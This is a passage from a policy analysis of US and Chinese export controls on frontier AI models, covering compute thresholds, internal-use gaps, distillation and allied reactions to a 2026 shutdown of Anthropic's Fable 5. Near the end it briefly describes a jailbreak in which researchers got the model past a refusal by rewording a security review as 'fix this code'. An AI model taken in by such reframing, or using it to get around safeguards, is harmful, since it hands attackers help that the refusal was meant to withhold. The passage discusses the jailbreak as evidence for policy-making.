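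A law that required testing before release would not have this gap. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used a June 2026 essay to endorse such a law, including a government power to block unsafe releases.

### Models used only inside the company

Even a law about releases would miss a model that its developer never releases. Developers use new models for their own programming and research, and a model with access to a company's systems could insert flaws into the company's code or help a dishonest employee of any nationality steal from the company.

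The deemed export rule covers some internal use, and it can apply early in training. An Indian engineer on the training team may handle the weights from the first day, long before the model can do anything worth testing. But the weights keep changing during training, and a license covers only the item described in the application. BIS couldn't review every saved version, so it would have to license the whole training project and specify when the developer must stop and test, perhaps each time the number of training operations doubled.

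That would bring export law quite close to supervising how companies develop AI. It would also be arbitrary, because a company with one Indian engineer on the team would need the license and an otherwise identical company without one would not.

### Models trained abroad

Even if BIS restored its 2025 rule on weights trained abroad with controlled American chips, a French developer whose equipment was not subject to the EAR would not need a license. The rule on deemed exports would not cover the developer either, because a French engineer who reads French weights in Paris receives no American technology.

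A commentary from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes Chinese models as entirely beyond the reach of US export controls. This slightly overstates the legal position, because the 2025 rule would have covered a Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips. In practice it seems right, since BIS can't inspect a laboratory in Beijing or stop it from sending a file.

BIS can threaten the supply of chips. In its November 2026 rule, it warned that countries tolerating evasion might face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the US export control system. It could use similar threats to press a foreign government to have its developers' models tested. However, such threats work best on countries that want American chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser say Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers.

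The European Union deals with foreign models by regulating what companies offer in its market. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess the risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents, wherever they trained the model. The United States could regulate foreign models sold to Americans similarly, but not under an export statute.

### Harm before anyone needs a license

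A developer that applies to send weights to Norway may have been running the model on a server in California for months. A thief who copied the weights from that server during that time would be exporting them illegally, without applying for a license. BIS's 2025 storage conditions would not have protected the server either, because they applied to copies sent abroad under the license exception.

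Fable 5 was open to the public for three days before Lutnick's letter arrived. If somebody had used it to write a working exploit on the second day, they would still have had the exploit after the shutdown.

Testing before release is better, but it doesn't find everything. Even if BIS had required the US and British reviews that Fable 5 went through, and had accepted the result, Amazon's researchers could still have found their technique afterwards. BIS can respond to a later discovery like this only if it keeps the power to reopen the export license, and that power makes foreign customers nervous.

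### Which models a compute threshold catches

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained between 45 and 148 models above BIS's 2025 threshold of 10^26 training operations. Many of these will be unremarkable by then. The threshold would also cover a model that only generates video, if training it took that many operations.

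More training compute doesn't reliably make a model more capable, even within one company. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year and was worse at most tasks. A compute threshold between the two would have required testing GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

The threshold also misses models that developers train efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. BIS's formula of six operations per parameter per token puts V3's training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, 3% of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it made from V3 with relatively little further training. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's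 o1, then one of the best closed models, on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

Distillation makes the problem worse. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success of its own attempts.

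BIS's rule against avoiding the threshold in this way would not have applied, because the teacher's text made up far less than a tenth of the student's training data. Alibaba had trained the Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples would total 8 billion tokens, less than a tenth of one percent of that amount. 4E091 would not have covered these models anyway because they were open, but a developer of closed models could use the same method.

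Small specialized models are another gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, also used 10^26 operations as its general threshold for reporting, but set it at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS did not include the lower threshold in 4E091.

A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which developers to examine, but a model below it isn't necessarily safe. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and it can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds.

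### China's draft control

China has proposed an export control on frontier models, with several alternative thresholds for coverage. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft addition to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The draft lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until November 15 to comment, and the ministries don't appear to have published a final version.

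According to Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, the draft could restrict the export of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with state media, says in an explanation carried by the Chinese news site Phoenix News (2026) that China would also ban exports of models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data".

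A size threshold catches some models that a compute threshold misses. Chan reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters. If a model of that size used 50 billion parameters for each token and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, training would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of BIS's old threshold. Conversely, BIS's rule would have covered the closed trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, but that model is only half the size of China's proposed threshold.

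Using several thresholds makes a control harder to avoid. A developer could easily stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, but the model might still count as world-leading. But someone would have to measure whether it does, and the announcement doesn't name a tester.

The draft also lists some dangerous abilities directly. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson (2026) said China would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether the second entry would cover a general-purpose model that is good at finding vulnerabilities.

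China and BIS drew the line between exporting a model and using it in nearly the same place:

| What the developer does | BIS's January 2025 rule | China's draft, for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the weights on its own cloud abroad | Often no application, if storage is secure | Export, but an automatic license may be available |
| Installs the model at a foreign customer's site | License, unless an exception applies | License |
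| Lets foreigners use it through an API or app | Not covered | Not covered |
| Publishes the weights | Not covered | Automatic license |

The last row shows the main difference. China would treat a new open release as an export and then approve it almost at once. Material that is already public would be exempt.

Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or sell control of it to a foreign owner. They have to state who the parties are, where the technology is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. They don't have to test the technology or submit an evaluation, and they judge for themselves whether it is on the list.

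The spokesperson gave misuse and loss of control as reasons for the draft, but registration can't show which models pose those risks. Registration also seems quick. Phoenix News reported a week after the announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad.

China does review models, but under a different law. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that every public-facing AI service must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before deployment, and that more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. The review is partly about political content, so it is a poor template for testing dangerous capabilities. It also apparently doesn't cover systems used only inside a company. But it covers models offered only to Chinese users, because it doesn't depend on exports.

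### Is the same capability available elsewhere?

Critics of the June letter argue that export controls can't contain an ability that foreigners can get from someone else. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla chief technology officer Krikorian cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Krikorian also points to the Chinese models Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, which came out around the time of the shutdown.

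The British result shows that Anthropic had no monopoly on this ability, although ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Both models are American, so the result doesn't show that the ability was available outside American control, and a rule for the whole industry would cover both. Krikorian admits that the Chinese releases don't prove parity with Mythos. Anthropic's own comparison of Fable 5 with Kimi K2.7 is more direct evidence, but much narrower.

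Some of the critics' evidence supports a testing requirement. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the security experts who asked the White House to lift the restrictions described Chinese open-weight models as "only months behind the best American models". CEPA likewise expects Chinese systems to match Fable 5 within months. If Chinese models are months behind, the most dangerous new abilities will usually appear first in American models, where testing required by the US can find them.

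A lead of a few months could be valuable for testing, even if it is too short to keep other countries from getting a capability. Suppose Chinese open models are six months behind and an evaluation takes two months. Officials would then have about four months to warn power companies and software makers about what anyone will soon be able to download.

Krikorian concedes that export controls can provide "friction and time". The value of that time depends on how defenders use it. By late May, Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 vulnerabilities its models had helped find, and the projects had patched only 97, about 6%. That backlog is a good reason to slow attackers. But the people working through it also need the models, and they lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the June letter.

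Amazon's technique shows how hard it is to separate the two groups. CEPA says the researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. The model refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code", which is the same request a defender would make.

### Will foreign customers go elsewhere?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls drive foreigners to Chinese and open models. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised its borderless access. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana marketed its Fugu Ultra as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls.

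They call all three announcements responses to the letter. The marketing may well have been, but frontier models take a long time to train, so the developers must have done most of the work before the letter. The releases show that competitors saw an opportunity, but they don't show how many customers those competitors won.

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. This is strong evidence that many developers find Chinese models good enough, but weaker evidence about export controls, because the growth began long before June and low prices could explain much of it. OpenRouter's data also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

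Allied politicians reacted angrily to the shutdown. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called it a wake-up call and said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were studying or trying out. Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised companies to start planning for AI models to become unavailable.

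It is too early to say how much business American developers will lose over this. Bracy also mentions the European Commission's technological sovereignty package and Canada's new AI strategy, but both came out before the letter. The shutdown strengthened an existing movement, and governments that want their own AI will need years to build it.

Most of these complaints are about losing access suddenly, for reasons nobody had published. A hospital in London might accept waiting two months for a new model if it could then rely on keeping it. It would have much more reason to choose a weaker open model if a letter from BIS could end its access to the better one without warning. BIS could reduce that fear by promising notice and a transition period except in emergencies, though it would then be slower to act on a jailbreak found after release.

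Sharing the evidence would help too. Krikorian says the administration told its own AI testing unit, CAISI, to stop publishing while it carried out the June order, so foreign governments had to take the danger on trust. If CAISI shared its results with the UK's AI Security Institute and let the institute's staff repeat the important tests, British officials could judge for themselves whether a delay was justified.
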